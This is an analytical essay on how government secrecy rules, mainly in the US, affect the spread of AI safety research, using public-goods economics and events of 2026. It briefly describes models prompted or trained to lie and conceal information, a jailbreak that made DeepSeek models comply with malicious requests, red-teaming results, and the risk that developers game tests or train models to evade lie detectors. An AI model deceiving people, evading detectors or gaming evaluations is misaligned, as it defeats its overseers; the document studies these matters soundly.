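# Secrecy in State-Funded AI Safety Research and Its Cost to Other Countries and Developers

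## Why AI safety research can be a global public good

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and on finding out when they do not. Companies and charities fund some of it, and so do governments, often because they want weapons they can rely on and networks that rivals cannot break into. A finding from government-funded work could also help a developer in another country build a safer system, if the developer can see it.

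In June 2026, three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a method for detecting when a language model lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The researchers ask a model which country a famous city is in, after instructing it to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then ask whether it lied in its last message. As the model answers yes or no, they record its activations (the numbers that pass through one of its layers) and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the lies from the honest answers.

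The probe works moderately well. Its median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, was 0.81 on models the team had prompted to lie and 0.65 on models trained to hide something. Guessing would score 0.5. One of the trained models assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies having any information about her gender. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

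They released their data, the trained models and the detectors. By September, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had tested the probe again, alongside seven others, on answers from personas that contradict the facts. In November, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues at BRAC University in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested their own detectors on labelled lies and honest answers that the Institute had released, and trained a comparison probe on part of the same data (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). The British state had paid for that data, so its use in Bangladesh is an example of what economists call a spillover, a benefit that research brings to people who did not pay for it.

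Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found a discrepancy in its released calibration code. When they corrected it, the probe's detection rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. Because the Institute is not a defence ministry, this example does not show how military funding affects publication.

### The kinds of safety research

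A meeting in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which confines the field to technical work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The main kinds are these:

- Alignment is building or modifying a system so that its behaviour, goals and values match what people intend.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to learn how it arrives at its output. The lie-detection probe draws on it.
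- Robustness research aims to keep a system reliable when the input is unusual or when an attacker has chosen it.
- Evaluation is testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities, weaknesses or unwanted behaviour; evaluation research devises the tests.
- Control is monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where necessary.

A government can share methods, test results and access to models separately. For example, it could publish every method it has without giving foreigners access to the model it tried them on. A developer can use a published method to examine its own model, but the results of a government's test of one company's model may be of little use to anyone building another.

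### Public, club and private goods

A good is non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable when keeping people from using it would be prohibitively costly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes these two properties from the economists Paul Samuelson and William Oakland, and gives street lighting and knowledge as examples of goods that have both. Goods fall into four types, depending on whether they have both properties, only one or the other, or neither.

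| | Exclusion is practical | Exclusion is impractical |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an hour on a computing cluster | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
| Non-rival | Club good: a probe that allied governments share and keep from everyone else | Public good: a published probe |

With a global public good, one country's use leaves no less for the others, and no country can keep another from using it.

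Private funding for public goods tends to fall short because whoever pays bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to exploratory AI safety research, saying there are strong grounds to suspect an undersupply because the research has large spillovers and heavy upfront costs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to pay for research that would prevent them. These arguments are inferences from economic theory, but they are the usual case for public funding, which includes defence budgets.

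Suppose the British government had classified the probe, formally deciding that disclosure would damage national security and limiting it to people with clearance. The probe would still have been non-rival, because sending a copy to Dhaka would have taken nothing from London. But it would have become excludable, which would have turned it from a public good into a club good, or into something a single ministry kept to itself. Two armies cannot drive the same tank at once, so a state has to guard its tanks to keep using them. It can share a safety method and still use it, so its reason for withholding one must be what the recipients might do with it.

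Whether knowledge is open to all depends in large part on institutions. *Public Goods and the Public Domain* (2004) distinguishes the two concepts because information can have the properties of a public good, but somebody has to set up the public domain. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in a text reposted as P2P Foundation's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, calls knowledge an impure public good because its owner can keep some of the returns. He notes that some firms prefer trade secrecy to patents because patents disclose so much to competitors.

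Archibugi and Filippetti (2015) argue in *Knowledge as global public good* that knowledge is non-excludable in the long run. They observe that armies and companies invest in knowledge to use it against their rivals and seldom manage to keep it to themselves. But they add that moving knowledge from producers to users is not cheap, even when nobody hides it.

### Joint products

One reason a state might pay for something that benefits everyone is that the same purchase also gives it a benefit of its own. Cornes and Sandler (1984) modeled such purchases in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* and applied the model to military alliances, where one country's arsenal serves its own purposes and also protects its allies.

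In the model a buyer spends an income on $q$ units of some good, at price $p$ each, and on everything else, $c$. Every unit of $q$ yields $\beta$ units of a private benefit $x$ and $\gamma$ units of a public benefit $z$. The buyer's welfare depends on $c$, on $x$, and on $Z$, the total of everybody's $z$. The buyer goes on purchasing $q$ until

$$p = \beta \cdot MRS_x + \gamma \cdot MRS_z$$

where each $MRS$ (marginal rate of substitution) is the amount of $c$ that the buyer would give up for one more unit of that benefit.

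When a defence ministry buys safety research, the research can make weapons more reliable and produce safety knowledge that any developer could use. The military benefit alone may justify the price, in which case the ministry will fund the research even if it cares nothing for safety elsewhere. But the ministry does not count what other countries would gain, so it will tend to buy less research than would be best for everyone together.

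Research differs from the arsenal in one respect. In Cornes and Sandler's model, the public benefit from one buyer reaches all the others automatically, but a safety method reaches them only if its owner releases it. Let $s$ be the share of the knowledge that the ministry releases, so that the rest of the world receives $s\gamma q$ instead of $\gamma q$. The ministry's own condition for buying does not contain $s$, so it can set $s$ to zero, keep the full military benefit and go on funding the work. If publication would also help an enemy, then $\beta$ shrinks as $s$ grows, and the ministry has a reason to keep the method secret.

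The model also bears on how one state responds to another's research. With an ordinary public good, each buyer is expected to provide less when others provide more, which Cornes and Sandler call an "easy ride". Joint products can reverse this. If foreign safety research makes a ministry's own military benefit more valuable to it, the ministry may spend more when others publish more. Cornes and Sandler's *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (1994) shows that this reversal can occur even without an income effect. Theory alone does not settle which response to expect from defence ministries.

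### How well the idea fits AI safety

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and declared it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels reproduced their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Six months later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report on how far that description holds.

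Blomquist and colleagues usefully distinguish an outcome from the tools used to achieve it. The outcome is a world whose AI systems are safe and controllable, which benefits everyone, as a stable climate does. They accept that the tools, such as standards, test suites and research, may be rival or excludable even when the outcome is neither. For example, if a ministry uses a secret method to keep its own AI systems from failing, other countries still get some benefit.

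The report also considers whose effort counts. A fundamental advance in robustness or in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) is a "single best-shot" good, because one success anywhere is enough if others can then adopt it. AI Impacts (2016) had already compared the technical part of AI safety to asteroid defence, which a single country might well pay for alone. But Blomquist and colleagues also point to a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere can endanger everybody. A breakthrough that one government keeps to itself provides the single success but does not make development elsewhere safer.

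They find that AI safety research fits the definition of a public good imperfectly. Even if the findings are shared, the computing power, money and specialised staff behind them are rival and excludable. The team in Dhaka, for example, had to run its models remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric. States may also keep safety tools private to hold a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. According to the report, framing safety as a national security issue can attract attention and resources, but it can also narrow the range of risks people consider and complicate work across borders.

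Blomquist and colleagues describe a harder difficulty, the "safety-capability paradox". Better interpretability may improve oversight and also make more powerful applications possible. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the same concern about general software for safety research, which might also speed up capabilities work. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be cleanly separated from capabilities work, such as incident response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. They think alignment research and reliability improvements cannot. This is a problem for the joint-product account, because reliability is much of what a military buyer pays for.

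*The Singapore Consensus* is more hopeful. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still collaborate on safety information, and it says that certain safety advances give little competitive advantage. The disagreement is about how much advantage a given piece of research gives, and that can't be settled for weapons by analogy with airliners. The 2025 report also relies largely on analogies, to climate, nuclear safety and public health, and describes itself as a research agenda.

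### The argument in five claims

This naturally raises the worry that military funding deprives the world of safety knowledge it would otherwise have had. The argument depends on five claims, any one of which could be false even if the other four are true. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, then the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

1. States fund AI safety research for military reasons. If most public money for safety has civilian aims, the argument may be sound and still cover very little research.

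2. Research that states fund for those reasons is likelier to end up restricted than other safety research. Classification and export control (licensing rules for what goes to foreigners) make restriction possible, but a defence agency can also pay a university to do work that it then publishes. The comparison matters as well. Companies keep trade secrets, so the alternative to a restricted government result is not always an open one.

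3. Restricted results do not reach other developers and states. Archibugi and Filippetti's observation about armies tells against this in the long run. Results may leak, or somebody else may discover the same thing, and in that case secrecy costs the outsiders a delay, which may still be serious in a field that moves this fast.

4. Others would have used the results. A technique fitted to one weapon may be worthless to a company that makes chatbots, and a poor laboratory may lack the computers to apply a good one. The lie-detection work did find users abroad within months. Those users were researchers, however, and a developer guarding a live product with the probe would be stronger evidence.

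5. The loss to others outweighs the gain in security. A published lie detector is also something to train a deceptive model against, and *The Singapore Consensus* itself wants evaluation material kept secure so that developers cannot game the tests. A government could therefore withhold a result that many people would have used and still be right to do so. Judging this takes an estimate of both sides: the harm that disclosure would have done, and the spillovers lost, which economists have measured in other sciences.

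## The rules that let a government keep research back

Several American rules can keep AI safety research from the public. An official may classify it, a contract may forbid the researchers to publish without approval, or an export rule may require a licence before they show it to a foreign colleague. These rules differ in who makes the decision, what information they cover and who must follow them. Congress and earlier presidents created most of them with weapons, ciphers and nuclear physics in mind.

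### Classification

Classification rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Exemption 1*, lists as the order in force. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president and designated agency heads hold this authority, and they can delegate it in writing to other officials.
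- The information belongs to the US government, is under its control, or comes from work done by or for it.
- It concerns at least one of eight subjects, which include weapons systems, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- The official could reasonably expect unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

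The list of subjects suits evaluation well, because a test of a military model produces a record of its vulnerabilities.

To read classified information, a person needs a favourable security decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know". The order defines need-to-know as needing the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A foreign company building a chatbot performs no such function for the United States, so it would fail the test however trustworthy it was. An agency may share classified information with a foreign government under certain conditions. If it shares a safety method only with allies, the method becomes a club good, available only to members of the group.

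The order forbids officials to classify basic research information "not clearly related to the national security", but this protection does not extend to applied research. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes basic research as work done primarily to acquire new knowledge, and applied research as work with a specific practical aim. By those definitions, a study of how language models represent truth is basic research, while a lie detector for a targeting system is applied research with an obvious connection to national security.

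Officials must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. Outsiders cannot enforce this rule in court.

After the first decision to classify information, people without classification authority apply that decision to new documents. They copy the markings from their sources or follow a classification guide, which lists the facts that staff must treat as secret. If a guide lists a model's failure rates, an engineer who measures them has to mark the result as classified, and nobody at that point considers how useful it would be to other developers. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts do not.

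Under the order, an official who cannot name an earlier date sets declassification ten years ahead, or up to 25 years ahead if the information is sensitive enough. The order forbids indefinite classification, but ten years is a long time in a field where outsiders were testing the UK AI Security Institute's lie detector within three months.

Publication is hard to reverse. An agency may reclassify information it has properly released only if it can reasonably recover that information without drawing attention to it, which it could hardly do with a probe that strangers have downloaded. A leak, however, does not automatically declassify anything.

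The order binds federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. Those who violate it face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to loss of access to classified information, and criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act add heavier penalties. A university researcher on a federal grant who thinks a result needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

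### Restricted Data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some data are secret from the moment somebody creates them, without a decision by any official. Lawyers call this "born secret". The Act calls these data Restricted Data, and they include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. They stay secret until the government declassifies them or removes them from the category. The definition does not depend on who did the work, so it can cover a calculation by a private physicist with no government money. Executive Order 13526 leaves these data to the Act.

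Very little AI safety research falls under this definition. A method for reading a model's activations, for example, does not. But a tester who asks a model to help design a nuclear bomb may produce Restricted Data, both in the questions and in any correct answers. The tester could then publish the general procedure and perhaps a coarse result, but not the transcripts.

The Act matters more as a precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose it as a model for classifying AI research, including research done outside government. They acknowledge that Congress would have to pass new legislation to do this.

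### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The main statement in favour of openness in federally funded science is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It responded to concern that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities. The directive cites a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, the former president of Cornell University, which had found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss.

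The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Because it includes applied research, this category is wider than the "basic research" that Executive Order 13526 protects.

Its policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and it must review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

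Under the directive, an agency that dislikes a finding cannot simply ask the university to withhold it. The agency would have to classify the finding, which means satisfying all four conditions of the executive order. The directive still leaves gaps. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, reported a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that could still let the administration exert control. The exception for statutes is wide, since export control rests on statute. The directive also protects research only if the agency accepts that the work is fundamental. Because the directive is presidential policy, a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

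It was still in use in 2026. The Department of War's current guide to reviewing proposals cites it to define fundamental research. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, calls it "still-current" but thinks its premise, that open research is a strategic advantage, is under pressure. In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) described American research as open and told agencies to roll back over-classification. Its stated reason was that over-classification keeps people out of national security work, which is not an argument for sharing the results with foreigners.

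The recent restrictions mostly concern whom researchers work with. The Department of War's guide bars it from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with an organisation on any of thirteen government lists, or with equipment from such an organisation. The National Science Foundation, a major civilian funder of university science, announced a similar ban in July 2026 and intends to apply it in the fiscal year that began in October, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*.

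The Department of War also told selected universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August, assess how exposed their sensitive or export-controlled research was, and end problematic partnerships. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the order went to 30 universities and that some have since cut ties.

It is debatable whether these bans are consistent with NSDD-189. Choosing partners is part of conducting research, and Congress required the ban for only one of the thirteen lists. The Department extended it to the other twelve through its own memoranda. The Department could reply that it is only choosing what to pay for. Either way, the bans do not stop a funded team from publishing. A researcher at a listed Chinese university can still read the finished paper but misses the unpublished know-how that comes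 from working on it.

### Controls on unclassified research

An agency can also restrict research that it has not classified, for example by treating it as controlled unclassified information. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, described a dispute over an earlier category, "sensitive but unclassified" information. Agencies had discretion over what the label covered, and critics warned that wider controls would hamper oversight and scientific communication. In 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13556 replaced the agencies' separate labels with a single system overseen by the National Archives.

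The system covers information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit the control, so an official cannot invent a category to withhold an awkward result. But the existing categories include export-controlled information and technical information with military uses. People need a lawful government purpose to see the information, but not a security clearance, and a further marking can exclude all foreigners. The rules bind federal agencies directly and contractors through their contracts.

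A government can also keep research back through prepublication review. The Department of War's standard disclosure clause, numbered 252.204-7000 and last revised in 2016, forbids a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before release and must impose a similar duty on subcontractors. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research under NSDD-189.

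The clause gives the contracting officer two chances to restrict the work. If the officer does not accept at the outset that the project is fundamental research, every later paper needs approval, which the officer can refuse without showing any damage to national security. Someone classifying the same paper would have to show such damage, so the clause is easier to use than classification. The public has little way of knowing how often officers refuse.

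Patent secrecy orders can reach research that the government did not fund. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications. If an agency head concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it if the agency finds that the danger continues. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway may lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply may claim compensation. The procedure does not apply to safety researchers who post their methods online and never seek a patent, because it begins with a patent application.

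### Export control

Export controls apply to both private and public research. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military applications, and the State Department controls military technology. Either may require a licence before controlled technical knowledge goes abroad. Both also treat releasing such knowledge to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known under the Commerce rules as a deemed export. Explaining a controlled technique to a foreign colleague in the same office can therefore count as an export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has a similar protected status.

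Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the Commerce rules. The first is for published knowledge, which is unclassified and open to the public without restrictions on further circulation. It needs no licence. The second is for fundamental research and applies before publication. According to the same Mayer Brown article, it covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. They may then work even with nationals of countries of concern, but only if they have accepted no restrictions on the research for proprietary or national security reasons.

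A prepublication clause can therefore limit who works on a project as well as delay publication. If a sponsor may veto publication, the team loses the fundamental-research exclusion, and a foreign doctoral student may need a licence to take part. Whether the student needs one depends on the technology, the student's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Much software research is not on any control list that would require a licence for most countries, so losing the exclusion does not automatically close the work to foreigners. The State Department's rules are stricter because their exclusion covers only accredited American institutions of higher education.

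The Commerce Department can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence, as it did in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models. That order restricted access to the models but did not forbid anyone to publish research about them.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including most foreigners, may ask a federal agency for its records. The Act's exemptions let an agency refuse but do not forbid researchers to publish, so they matter mainly for work that agencies already hold. Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 can cover safety research that the government conducts or funds, while exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies submit to the government.

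Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers records that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order, according to the text given by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A secret marking alone is therefore not enough, and a judge can examine the classification, although judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects, if that statute either requires the agency to withhold them or specifies what the agency may withhold. The Atomic Energy Act is one such statute. Another lets the Pentagon withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting the data would require a licence. Export controls can therefore keep an unclassified method from American newspapers as well as foreign laboratories.

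Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold memoranda and letters within or between agencies, whether or not they concern security, if the government could keep them from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include drafts and recommendations written before a decision. An agency could use the exemption to withhold a draft evaluation report, but it generally has to release facts that it can separate from the advice. Since 2016 the agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, and it cannot claim the privilege for deliberations once the records are 25 years old.

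### The constitutional objection

American courts generally enforce the terms of contracts, clearances and grants against people who have accepted them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the CIA's agreement with a former officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. The constitutional difficulty arises when the government tries to silence a researcher who has not agreed to any such terms.

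Under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher argue that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research and probably commercial research too, although commercial research may count as a less protected form of speech.

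Mark and Scher's main example is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. The government classed cryptographic software as a munition and required a licence. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with Bernstein that source code is speech. An appeals panel later ruled for him too, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The case is therefore not binding precedent, as Mark and Scher point out, and the law on software as speech remains unsettled.

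One argument for secrecy is that some knowledge is dangerous enough to justify restricting its publication, as Congress has already done with information about nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the restraint was lawful. Mark and Scher think a research classification scheme might survive a legal challenge if the government could persuade a court that misaligned AI is dangerous enough to justify it.

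The argument that publication would do immediate and irreparable harm works better for research that makes AI more powerful than for research that makes it safer. If misaligned AI is the danger, a method for detecting misalignment reduces it, so the government would have to argue that publishing the method would do such harm in some other way. It might manage this for a technique that shows attackers how to disable a model's safeguards, but it would struggle to do so for an ordinary method of detecting when a model is lying.

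*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes legal bans on research that advances towards AI far more capable than people, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Safety research would escape such a ban only if officials could tell it apart from capabilities research, and Blomquist and colleagues doubt that they always can.

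Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. If they are right, the government has more legal freedom to restrict access to a model than to restrict papers about it.

Scientists need no legal authority to withhold their own research, and neither does a company that declines to publish a safety method today. Mark and Scher note that Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld papers in 1940, before there was a government secrecy system for atomic research.

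### Secrecy law in Britain and China

British ministers set classification levels by policy, and criminal law punishes disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, Crown servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make an unauthorised and damaging disclosure about defence or certain other subjects. The Act covers staff of the UK AI Security Institute as civil servants or contractors, but most of their published methods would be hard to describe as damaging.

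Under the National Security Act 2023, anyone who obtains or discloses protected information can face up to life imprisonment, but the prosecution must show a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom and a connection to a foreign power. Publishing an ordinary scientific paper would involve neither. Britain also protects research from export control by statute, while the United States relies largely on regulations. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research only as far as necessary.

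China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, is broader than Executive Order 13526. It covers matters of national security and national interests, including science and technology, and all organisations and citizens must protect state secrets. The definition does not require the state to have paid for the information or to own it, as the American order in effect does. The revised law also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have adverse effects if disclosed. It has no equivalent of the American rule that fundamental research stays open unless an official classifies it, and a Chinese researcher has no practical way to bring a lawsuit like Bernstein's.

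### One method under four arrangements

Suppose an American team finds a way to tell from a model's activations when the model is concealing information. Who may legally read the result depends on where the team works, even though the mathematics is the same.

| Arrangement | Who may read the method at first | Who can open it to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| University grant | The team and anyone it tells | The researchers |
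| Contract with prepublication review | The contractor's staff and the sponsor | The contracting officer |
| National laboratory, classified model | Cleared people with a need to know | An official with declassification authority |
| Company and government tester | People the company chooses and the tester's staff | The company |

With a university grant, the funding agency has decided before the award that the work needs no classification, so NSDD-189 leaves the researchers free to publish. The fundamental-research exclusion lets a foreign student help develop the method, but it covers the results of the research, not everything used to produce them. If the sponsor supplies an export-controlled model to test, the student may still need a licence to work with it. Once the paper is published, a laboratory in Dhaka or Beijing can use it.

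Under a contract with prepublication review, the contractor may not send an unclassified method to anyone outside the organisation until the contracting officer agrees. Foreign employees may read it only if no licence is needed or the employer has one. If the officer approves publication, the result is as open as the university's result. If the officer refuses, a journalist can request any copy the agency holds, and the agency can look for an exemption to withhold it.

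A team at a national laboratory might develop a method for detecting concealment using a model trained on classified data. The activations it records may reveal some of those data, and its examples of concealment may reveal how a weapon fails. A classification guide could require staff to mark the whole paper secret. A foreign developer could then read it only if an agency shared it with the developer's government and that government was allowed to pass it on. If the examples contain nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act also applies. However, the 2009 executive order on classification tells classifiers to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum, or to prepare an unclassified version, whenever practicable. The laboratory might therefore publish the mathematics with harmless examples.

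When a company lends a method to a government tester, the company still owns the method and may publish it, sell it or keep it as a trade secret. The tester's staff face criminal penalties if they disclose trade secrets without authority. A rival cannot obtain the method through the Freedom of Information Act, because exemption 4 covers trade secrets. The tester's copy may count as information under government control, which the government could classify. On a natural reading, the classification order would not cover the company's own copy, because the company produced the method for itself.

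The government can more easily keep test results secret, because it produces them. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instructed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) write in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that a test for cyber or weapons capabilities could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it, which would matter if the tester or the company employed foreigners. If the tester tried the company's method in a classified evaluation, the company could still publish the method, but its engineers might need security clearances to learn how well it had worked.

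## What the United States government withheld in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main unit for testing AI models, used to publish its results. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Commerce Department.

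In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When CAISI staff used a common jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. DeepSeek had already released its models' weights, so outsiders could repeat the tests. But the results suited the administration, and Lutnick cited them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Their publication is therefore weak evidence that CAISI would have published equally embarrassing results about an American model.

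NIST had already held back one study, reportedly for political reasons. In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, it took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. NIST never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the report told Wired that NIST had shelved it and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

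An agency can decline to publish a report, so keeping the red-teaming report from the public did not require classifying it. Companies in any country could have used the report to test their own products. Outsiders therefore suffered the kind of loss that people fear from military secrecy, although military secrecy was not the reported cause.

### A deleted notice and an executive order

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

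In May the Commerce Department removed a web notice about agreements for CAISI to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story, attributes the removal to White House officials, who were still completing an executive order on AI. The deletion had no legal force as a secrecy measure, since the public had already seen the notice. CAISI continued testing. Outsiders lost an official statement of whose models the government was examining, but no research.

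On 2 June the White House issued that order, number 14409, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

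Three of its provisions matter here. They appear in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group later filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy:

- Several agencies had 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process". It would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term that the order itself does not define.
- Within the same 60 days, agencies had to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer would ask the government whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before anyone else received it. The framework would also allow "trusted partners" to use the model early.
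- Within 30 days, agencies had to set up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies could coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities.

Only the first of these involves classification. It classifies an evaluation method, so it restricts one narrow kind of AI safety research. A developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which tasks the model had performed to cross it. A foreign government could not run the same test on a model made in its own country. The usual reason for guarding such material is to stop developers from gaming the tests.

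The order also told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of National Security Systems, the networks that carry classified, intelligence and critical military information. The director of the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence agency, oversees the security of those networks under a 1990 presidential directive. The agency therefore has a direct interest in knowing how well an AI model can attack them, and it has long experience of keeping such knowledge secret. CAISI, by contrast, was set up to inform companies and the public.

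### CAISI stops publishing its assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to the Hindustan Times version of the story, the halt was to last while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

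This was an administrative instruction, so officials did not have to identify damage to national security, as classifying the assessments would have required.

When the Journal asked about the dispute, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In that reply, she gave no reason for keeping finished assessments private. The Journal's sources described a struggle over jurisdiction. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and some resented him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

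The episode is the closest thing in 2026 to a before-and-after comparison of civilian and security control. CAISI had the same legal status and much the same job in May and July, but it published no more assessments after security officials gained influence over model evaluation. Analysts told the Journal that public findings were unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. Two other circumstances may also have contributed. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks, which gave any government more reason for caution, and the White House was already quarrelling with Anthropic.

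The stated reason for the halt also became less convincing over time. The order's 60-day deadlines expired in early August, and officials said they had finished the framework by then, but CAISI's assessments did not reappear. That month, members of Congress began to ask why.

### The export order on two Claude models

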